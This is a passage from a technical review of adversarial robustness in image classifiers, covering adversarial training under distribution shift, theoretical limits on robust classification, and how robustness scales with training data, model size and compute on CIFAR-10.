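A comparison on ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual positions and settings, is less convincing. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did, whereas the fraction was roughly constant on pictures with common corruptions. They infer that adversarial training does harm specifically where spurious correlations break. But the fraction can also shrink just because a network is less accurate. Suppose ordinary networks follow a line in log-odds with a slope of one, and a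 network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet gets 35% on ObjectNet. A network on the same line with 56% on ImageNet would get only 18% on ObjectNet. The fraction falls from 46% to 32%, although both networks have zero effective robustness. The pasted backgrounds are better evidence, because the less accurate networks lost *more* points there.

In their last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted the CIFAR-10 training images reddish for five classes and greenish for the other five, with some exceptions. The stronger the link between tint and class, the better an ordinarily trained network withstood attacks on images with the same link. The tint changed one colour channel by a quarter of its range, about eight times the usual L-infinity budget, so a small attack could not reverse it. This made the tint a robust feature, but it was also a shortcut, because a network that relied on it would do well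 under attack but badly if the tints changed.

### Whether robustness to attacks survives a shift

A network might still resist attacks on new data even if its clean accuracy falls. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack on five datasets, each divided into several domains. In PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on some domains and tested them on an unseen one.

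Robust accuracy can fall because the network gets more clean pictures wrong or because its correct answers become easier to overturn. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy separates the two, since it gives the share of correct answers that survive the attack:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, new domain | Correct answers that survive, training domains | Correct answers that survive, new domain |
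|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 74% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 14% |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 83.3% | 61.0% | 87% | 67% |

On the first three datasets, robust accuracy fell mostly because the network made more errors even without an attack; its correct answers were nearly as hard to overturn as before. On the wildlife pictures, correct answers became much easier to overturn. If the usual 74% of them had survived attack, robust accuracy at the new locations would have been about 20% instead of 4%. The hospital result lies in between. Clean accuracy was 91.4% at the new hospital, close to the 95.3% at the training hospitals, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would not notice that attacks had become much more effective.

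Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, which is fair for most of these datasets but hardly for TerraIncognita. They also found that TRADES, a more robust training method, gave higher robust accuracy on the new domain in all five cases. Improving robustness on the training domains therefore seems worthwhile, even where much of it is lost on the new domain.

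How different the domains looked did not predict how much robustness was lost. Some experiments used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and guarantees that the answer stays the same within some distance of the original. These guarantees carried over best to photographs, even though photographs were the domain least similar to the others by two standard measures. Against pixel changes, the average guaranteed distance fell by about 6% on new PACS domains and by about four times as much on images from the new hospital.

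### Fine-tuning on the new data

Adversarial training did not raise clean accuracy on the unseen domain in any of the five datasets. This looks inconsistent with research on transfer learning, which involves training an already trained network further on a new task. Alhamoud and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Salman and others that adversarially trained ImageNet networks make better starting points for new tasks than ordinary ones, although they are less accurate on ImageNet. Other researchers have explained the better transfer by saying that these networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

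The two results are compatible because transfer learning uses labelled examples from the new task to adjust how much weight the network gives each feature. A feature can therefore be useful in the new task even if the old weights would have produced wrong answers. For example, if a network has learned to detect both shape and grass, training it on labelled pictures of cows on beaches can reduce the weight it gives to grass. Without such pictures, it has no data showing that grass is no longer informative.

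Results on Waterbirds show a limit to this benefit. The final layer was trained on new labelled pictures, but the background matched the bird in 95% of them, and the adversarially trained features made the network more dependent on the background. Whether robust features help in a new task may therefore depend on whether its training data contain the same shortcut.

### Models that handle the shift but not the attack

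If vulnerability to adversarial examples and failure under distribution shift had the same cause, a model that overcame it should improve on both. Networks trained on very large image datasets are a good test because they perform much better under some natural shifts without any adversarial training.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two versions of ResNeXt-101, one trained on ImageNet alone and the other trained first on about a billion Instagram pictures, with their hashtags as labels. The extra data cut the error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Taori and colleagues tested the same two models under four PGD attacks with small budgets, the largest being 2/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. The extra data raised average accuracy only from 25.4% to 30.1%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a much smaller network, reached about 60%.

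Instagram contains many drawings and other artistic renditions, which ImageNet's collectors excluded, so ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for the network trained on Instagram images. This makes the result weaker evidence of general robustness. The comparison is still evidence against a single cause for adversarial vulnerability and failure under distribution shift, because it shows that a network can learn to recognise drawings and still be easily fooled by changes too small for people to see.

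### Effects by type of shift

| Shift | Effect of adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | Higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 for noise and many blurs; mostly lower on ImageNet | Yin and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Fog and low contrast | Much lower accuracy | Yin and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Neighbouring video frames | Effective robustness of about 5 to 7 points, but lower average accuracy | Taori and colleagues |
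| Recollected test set | Almost no effective robustness | Taori and colleagues |
| Drawings and other renditions | Up to 22.7 points of effective robustness; accuracy higher or lower depending on the network | Taori and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| New camera locations | Accuracy down from 44.1% to 27.5% | Alhamoud and colleagues |
| New hospital | Accuracy down from 93.6% to 91.4% | Alhamoud and colleagues |
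| Backgrounds that no longer match | Larger loss of accuracy, mainly after L2 training | Moayeri and colleagues |

The claim of a common cause holds only for some distribution shifts. Reliance on fragile, fine-grained patterns seems to contribute to adversarial examples and to errors in noise, in some kinds of blur and between similar video frames, and probably to errors on drawings. It can't be the main cause of failure in fog or on mismatched backgrounds, since training against it often makes those failures worse.

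Adversarial training is an imperfect way to test the claim because, besides removing fragile patterns, it lowers accuracy on clean data and can push a network towards large but spurious cues. These side effects could hide some of the benefit of removing the patterns. A method that removed only the fragile patterns would let researchers measure that benefit, but anyone choosing an adversarially trained model now has to accept the side effects too.

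## Whether a robust classifier exists and can be found

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary networks, and they still misclassify many attacked pictures. Better training might fix both problems, or they might be unavoidable. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. A network might also be too small to represent a robust classifier. Researchers have proved theorems about all of these possibilities, and they mostly disagree about whether photographs meet the theorems' assumptions.

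### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y in 95% of inputs and −y in the rest. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. A single weak feature is barely correlated with the label, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

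An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, about 0.11 here, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class. The budget is far too small to reverse x₁.

Now take any classifier with 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of clean inputs, x₁ points to the wrong class. Even if all the classifier's errors fall on these inputs, it gets only a fifth of them wrong, so in the other four-fifths it sides with the weak features against x₁. An attacked input with a correct x₁ looks exactly like a clean input from the other class with a wrong x₁. The classifier again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, and this time they mislead it. It is right on at most 20% of the 95% of inputs with a correct x₁, which gives a robust accuracy of 19%. (It gains nothing on the remaining 5%, which after the attack look like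 ordinary inputs from the other class.)

If x₁ is right with probability p and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only x₁ gets 95% on both measures. More data can't raise this limit, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

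The bound depends on x₁ sometimes disagreeing with the label. If they always agreed, a classifier could use x₁ alone and make no errors on clean or attacked inputs. For photographs, the corresponding assumption is that the robust features of some pictures all indicate one class, while the label is another that only faint patterns reveal. This assumption is hard to check because people assign the labels by looking at the pictures. Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

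### Small errors in high-dimensional spaces

Other theorems rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In many high-dimensional distributions, a region that contains even a small share of the data lies close to nearly all the rest. If a classifier misclassifies the inputs in such a region, most inputs are close to a misclassified one.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

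"Adversarial Spheres" studies classifiers that separate two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in n dimensions. It proves that if a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. The theorem places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors. A classifier that measures the length of the input and divides at 1.15 makes none, and an attacker has to move a point by 0.15 to fool it.

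Unlike in the spheres dataset, the geometry of MNIST doesn't force errors to be as close to the data as they are in practice. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits, and the average L2 distance from a digit to that region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces every picture from a list of independent Gaussian numbers, where smooth means that moving the list by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt. If a classifier assigns no more than half of all pictures to any one class, a change of norm 2L can alter its answer on more than 80% of pictures. Suppose L = 1 and pictures have the same typical norm as the lists. With 10,000 numbers in the list, a typical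 picture has norm 100, so the change is 2% of the picture's norm. With 100 numbers, it is 20%. If two classifiers rarely disagree, most of these changes fool both, which would explain why attacks transfer between classifiers.

The proof covers every way of dividing pictures into classes, including the way people do it. If photographs met the assumption, tiny changes would also alter what people see. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a long list of inputs can describe natural images.

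In Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, the assumption concerns how widely a class spreads over the space of possible pictures. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let U be the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over that space. If the classifier assigns no more than half the space to the class, the probability that a random picture from it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε is at least

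1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, this is 93%. But real pictures are far from evenly spread. If the pictures of a class filled a region in which each of the 3,072 values used only half its range, U would be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, or 37 times the usual budget. For L-infinity attacks at 8/255, the same formula guarantees nothing even with U = 1.

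Shafahi and colleagues also showed that dimension alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. The best achievable robustness stays the same if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the width of the images. Adversarially trained networks came close to this pattern, but ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger digits. CIFAR-10 images have slightly fewer input values than digits of 56 by 56 pixels, but networks trained on them were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

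### How far apart real classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether classes in real datasets are close enough for an attack to confuse them. For each picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label. The L-infinity distances for the closest pairs were:

| Dataset | Closest test and training pair | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget |
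|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

A few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures in the last two datasets are exceptions.

Yang and colleagues also proved that gaps between classes allow perfect robustness. Suppose any two possible pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack budget. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent, and that the task of Tsipras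 and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes overlap.

The theorem depends on the distance between all the pictures that two classes could contain, but the table covers only pictures that someone collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because random points in many dimensions are almost always far apart. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the Tsipras task with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair with opposite labels will be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the largest change the attacker can make. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on that task can have more than 19% robust accuracy. The measured gaps therefore can't rule out a similar conflict between clean and robust accuracy in photographs.

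Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. People see the same thing after a change within the usual perturbation limits, so a robust classifier with roughly human accuracy very probably exists for everyday photographs. It is less certain that one exists with the full accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

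### The number of training examples

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a robust classifier exists but takes more data to learn than an accurate one. The two classes are centred at θ and −θ, and each input value has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. The learner estimates θ by multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results, then uses the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

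With n examples, each weight has an error of about σ/√n. On an ordinary input, these errors multiply random noise, so their effects mostly cancel. An attacker pushes each input value against the sign of its weight, so every error adds to the damage. The classifier withstands the attack only if εσ/√n is below roughly 1. In the model, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy even when the noise level σ grows as the fourth root of the dimension d. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as ε²√d.

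With 3,072 inputs, σ = 4.8 and an L-infinity budget of 0.25, training on a single example gives about 99% clean accuracy but only about 50% robust accuracy, no better than guessing. Training on five examples brings robust accuracy above 99%. Robustness takes little extra data here, but it takes more as the dimension grows, whatever the learning method. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm has a robust error rate of almost one half if the number of training examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, where ε is the L-infinity budget and d is the number of inputs.

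This lower bound assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge of θ and that the noise in each input value is independent. Photographs violate the second assumption because neighbouring pixels vary together, and convolutional networks have some knowledge of images built into their design. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, much as in MNIST digits. There, a classifier that first rounds each value needs no extra examples to be robust, while a linear classifier again needs a number of examples that grows at least about as fast as the square root of d. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to an MNIST network made it nearly as robust as the best defences at a budget of 0.1.

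Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn show that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to identify it grows at most with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the Gaussian model, where there are about 2ᵈ candidates, around d examples are enough. They extend the argument to images that a neural network of limited size could approximately generate. This makes it unlikely that finding a robust classifier requires an infeasible amount of data, but their method has to compare all the candidates, which would take far too long.

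Experiments on CIFAR-10 do show a large generalisation gap under attack. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training pictures and 43.5% on test pictures. They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For TRADES, the adversarial training method with the highest robust accuracy in their CIFAR-10 comparison, the gap fell from 42.7 to 26.5 points. But most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the training pictures, and robust accuracy on test pictures rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasises the amount of training data as the obstacle to robust classifiers that generalise.

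A shortage of data doesn't easily explain the loss of *clean* accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST with few training examples and reduced it with many. Any sensible restriction on what a network can learn helps when data is scarce, but with plenty of data the restriction can remove useful patterns.

### The size of the model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the number of parameters a smooth model needs. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the L2 change in the input that causes it. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d inputs, so closely that its mean squared error is τ below the variance σ² of the noise in the labels. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

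Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × (τ/σ) × √(nd/p).

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions such a function is nearly constant over most inputs, so the chance that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

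For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Ignoring the constant factor, the logarithms and the factor τ/σ, a model with 50,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The minimum falls to about 3.9 with 10 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million. In this calculation, inputs have a typical length of about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. With a Lipschitz constant of 55, changing the input by less than 0.04 could therefore move the output from one label to the other. The law concerns the number of parameters relative to training data, unlike superposition, which concerns the number of features per dimension.

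The theorem has three main assumptions. The model's weights must not be astronomically large, which practical networks satisfy. The inputs must come from a distribution with the kind of concentration found on high-dimensional spheres, or from a mixture of such distributions. Photographs may have this only in a much smaller effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were also 40, the required number of parameters would fall from 154 million to 2 million. The labels must also contain noise, since otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly, as the length of the input does for the two spheres. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating as noise the few per cent of pictures that good models get wrong.

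With these guesses, they estimate that robust MNIST networks need between 1 and 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the size of robust networks at the time. They call the comparison highly speculative, in part because the experiments used L-infinity attacks and measured accuracy on test images.

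The proven version is weaker still. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version with a leading constant of 1/512, on the condition that nτ² is at least 4,096 × ln(16/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples and δ = 5%, τ has to be at least 0.69. Bubeck and Sellke's original condition requires about 0.82. But τ can't exceed the variance of the noise, which is only about 0.04 if 1% of two-class labels are wrong. CIFAR-10 is therefore too small for the theorem to apply, and the figure of 154 million is a guide to how the requirement grows with the dataset.

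Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters suffice for a smooth fit by placing a smooth bump over each training example, whose height equals the example's label. For CIFAR-10 this takes 50,000 × 3,073 numbers. The resulting function only memorises the training set and outputs zero for any picture far from every bump. The law also doesn't apply to a network whose training stops before it has fitted the noise. Even when a large network could represent a smooth fit, the law doesn't imply that training will find it.

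Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make a partial connection. An attacker with an L2 budget ε can change the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lε, which limits the robust error on the training set. On new data, no function can have a mean squared error below σ². Subtracting one from the other gives

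robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − ( √(σ² − τ) + Lε )².

A smooth network that fits noisy training labels perfectly still has higher robust error on new data than on the training set. For example, if σ² = 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, its robust error is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.04 on new data.

More and colleagues prove that such a gap forces L to grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had obtained the same rate for clean data without assuming concentration. In high dimensions this bound is almost trivial, since 50,000^(1/3,072) is only 1.004. When More and colleagues consider only functions with small error, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. Neither result involves the number of parameters, so they don't establish that larger models generalise better under attack.

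### Computational hardness

Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding the robust classifier might take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task where this happens. They start with Gaussian noise in many dimensions and choose a few directions at random. Along those directions, the two classes follow well-separated distributions that have the same mean, variance and many higher moments as the noise. Anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly, even against large changes to the input. An easily learned linear rule is also accurate but isn't robust.

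Their theorem covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include logistic regression and the usual forms of gradient descent. To learn a classifier that withstands even small attacks, any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the dimension, although a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn one. A follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), replaced this restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in that paper's task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs.

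Both tasks are designed so that no simple statistic reveals the robust pattern. Photographs can't be entirely like this, because adversarial training finds many robust features by gradient descent, and the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has about 75% robust accuracy. The theorems don't settle whether the features that such models still lack are equally easy to find.

### Which solution gradient descent finds

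Training can also end at a fragile solution when a robust one is easy to find. In the Tsipras task, this happens because the fragile solution is more accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier, trained on unlimited data, has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. If it is trained to minimise the adversarial loss instead, it relies on x₁, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 95% for any perturbation budget below 1. The proof requires the weak features to be slightly stronger than in the numerical example, and x₁ to match the label at most 97.5% of the time.

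On the two spheres, the robust solution is also the most accurate, but training can still fail to find it. Gilmer and colleagues used a small network that rotates its 500 inputs, squares them and computes a weighted sum. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of new examples, training found such weights. With a million examples, most of the weights ended up outside that range, although the network made no errors on 20 million test points. When the researchers started training from a perfect solution, the average loss continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, even if the network then misclassifies extremely rare ones.

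Later papers prove that gradient descent tends towards non-robust solutions in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies training points that are nearly at right angles to one another. Gradient descent with very small steps tends towards networks that separate the classes with small weights. The paper proves that all such networks are vulnerable to small L2 changes to the input, although robust networks that fit the same data exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to data that form clusters. In that setting the trained network also classifies new data well, so overfitting can't be the cause of its vulnerability.

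*Feature Averaging* (2025) describes how gradient descent can miss a robust network that exists. Suppose there are two classes of 50 clusters each, and the 100 cluster centres all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A robust network can have a separate neuron for each cluster and ignore weak responses. An attacker then has to move an input about 0.71, halfway to a centre of the other class. Gradient descent instead gives each neuron a mixture of all the centres in one class. An attacker can then shift the input by 0.01 against each of the 50 centres in its own class and by 0.01 towards each of the 50 in the other. Because these shifts are at right angles, together they move the input only 0.1. The total score for the right class falls from 1 to 0.5 and the other rises from 0 to 0.5, so the classes tie.

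These proofs require well-separated clusters and very shallow networks, so they don't carry over directly to deep networks trained on photographs, where different kinds of dog share most of their features. *Feature Averaging* also proves that the network learns the centres separately if the training labels identify the cluster rather than only the class. Yet ImageNet already has 1,000 fairly specific classes, and ordinary networks trained on it are still easy to fool, so coarse labels can be only part of the reason.

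## What happens to image robustness as data, models and compute grow

The theorems about sample size and model size don't predict how robust a real network will become, so researchers have measured it in two ways, with different results. Some scale up adversarial training, using more images, larger networks and more compute. Others compare ordinarily trained models of different sizes to see whether the larger ones are harder to fool.

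### Extra training pictures

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44%. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues reached 59.53% in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) by adding unlabelled photographs to the training set and having an ordinary classifier guess their labels. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues added computer-generated pictures to the training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Diffusion models turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step.

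RobustBench lists five CIFAR-10 results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, at the usual budget of 8/255:

| Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from the newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

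The training recipes also differed, so the extra pictures may not account for all of the gain. Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, keeping the network and training length fixed and changing only the share of generated pictures. Raising that share from zero to 90% increased clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.9% to 73.8%. Removing the remaining real pictures barely lowered accuracy.

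This is surprising, because the diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10. Its pictures contain only what it extracted from the 50,000 training pictures, plus whatever its design assumes about how pictures vary. So the original dataset must have held more information about robust classification than adversarial training was getting out of it. Overfitting is probably part of the reason. When adversarial training continues for a long time on a small dataset, robust accuracy on test pictures starts to fall while the training loss is still improving.

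Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also rewarded the classifier during adversarial training for matching the diffusion model's internal activations. Without generated pictures, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 20 million generated pictures, it raised a smaller network's robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.86%. The benefits of matching activations and adding generated pictures seem to overlap, at least on CIFAR-10.

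Huang and colleagues also doubt that realism is the main reason generated pictures help. They cite evidence that such pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that a network trained on them needed 11 directions in its last layer, instead of 14, to keep its clean accuracy. But a much larger set of experiments shows that realism does matter.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

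Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 230 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10. The eight networks had 6 million to 316 million parameters, and the datasets had 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The researchers also varied the pictures' realism, mainly by changing the diffusion model's number of steps. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. The datasets' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

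They then fitted formulas for the loss on test pictures. One of them, slightly rearranged, is

loss = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^u / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^v,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. The researchers estimated most of the constants from 40 runs on the most realistic dataset, and u and v from runs on three others. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets that they had not used for fitting.

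The floor depends on how realistic the pictures are. It was 0.56 for pictures with an FID of 1.76, and the formula gives 0.48 for perfect ones. This is fairly direct evidence that better pictures help, but it doesn't rule out the other effects Huang and colleagues describe.

The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. An adversarial training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, because the program has to run a ten-step attack first. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a whole run takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic additions and multiplications. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

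best N ∝ FLOPs^0.48, best D ∝ FLOPs^0.52.

For realistic pictures, the network and the dataset should therefore each grow about threefold when computation grows tenfold. For the least realistic pictures, a simpler fit suggested using most of the extra computation for a larger network.

By this standard, the 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run used a bigger network and 500 million training images, some of them repeated. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and 93.68% clean accuracy.

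### The predicted plateau

Converted from loss to accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfectly realistic images. Matching human performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs. They calculate that 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 would need 3,000 years to do this.

The largest run used in the fits had 316 million parameters and 100 million images and took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the human-level estimate extrapolates compute by a factor of four billion. Small errors in the fitted exponents would change that estimate enormously. The fits also cover only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different floor. They do support the more modest conclusion that robustness improves very slowly with scale under the existing method.

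Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). In their fits, extra compute improved adversarially trained networks less than ordinarily trained ones. Unlike Bartoldson and colleagues, they didn't model the quality of generated images, so their curves can't show how much a better generator would help.

Wu and colleagues switched from WideResNets to vision transformers, still with 50 million generated pictures. A transformer with about a third of WideResNet-70-16's parameters reached 71.31%. Using a larger transformer raised this to 72.17%, while training the smaller one three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The larger transformer, trained five times as long, reached 74.97%, which is less than four points above the smaller one's initial result and took a great deal more computation.

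### Attacked pictures that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the plateau was an error in their formulas or a property of the test. They took the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three researchers then labelled the unaltered versions.

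People gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures. If they would also be right on the 7,371 pictures that the network had classified correctly, as the researchers assumed, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%. The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. Of the 727 invalid pictures, some showed no clear object, and in about 280 most people saw the same wrong class as the network.

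The match between this 90% and the predicted plateau is less impressive than it looks. People's accuracy on the attacked pictures was 25% lower than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robust accuracy. The 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, are a better estimate of how much of the test has no right answer, although only three people, all from the same team, judged them.

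Even so, the finding exposes a problem with the test. The budget of 8/255 is supposed to ensure that an attacked picture keeps its correct label, but evidently an attack that changes no value by more than that (0.031) can turn some CIFAR-10 pictures into ones that most people assign to another class. This also confirms that the wide gaps Yang and colleagues measured between classes are a poor guide to how close possible pictures of different classes can be.

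In preliminary checks, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the same thing happens during adversarial training. The network then learns to give an attacked picture a label that no longer fits. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the loss of clean accuracy.

Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the invalid pictures do not explain the present gap between networks and people. The network's score had to rise because it had misclassified all the removed pictures, but attacks still fool it on a fifth of the rest. The flaw in the test would matter much more for a network that scored around 90%. To improve further, such a network would probably have to give some pictures labels that most people would no longer give them. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid pictures. Removing invalid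 ones by hand is a temporary fix, because an attack on another network would make different pictures invalid.

### Current records

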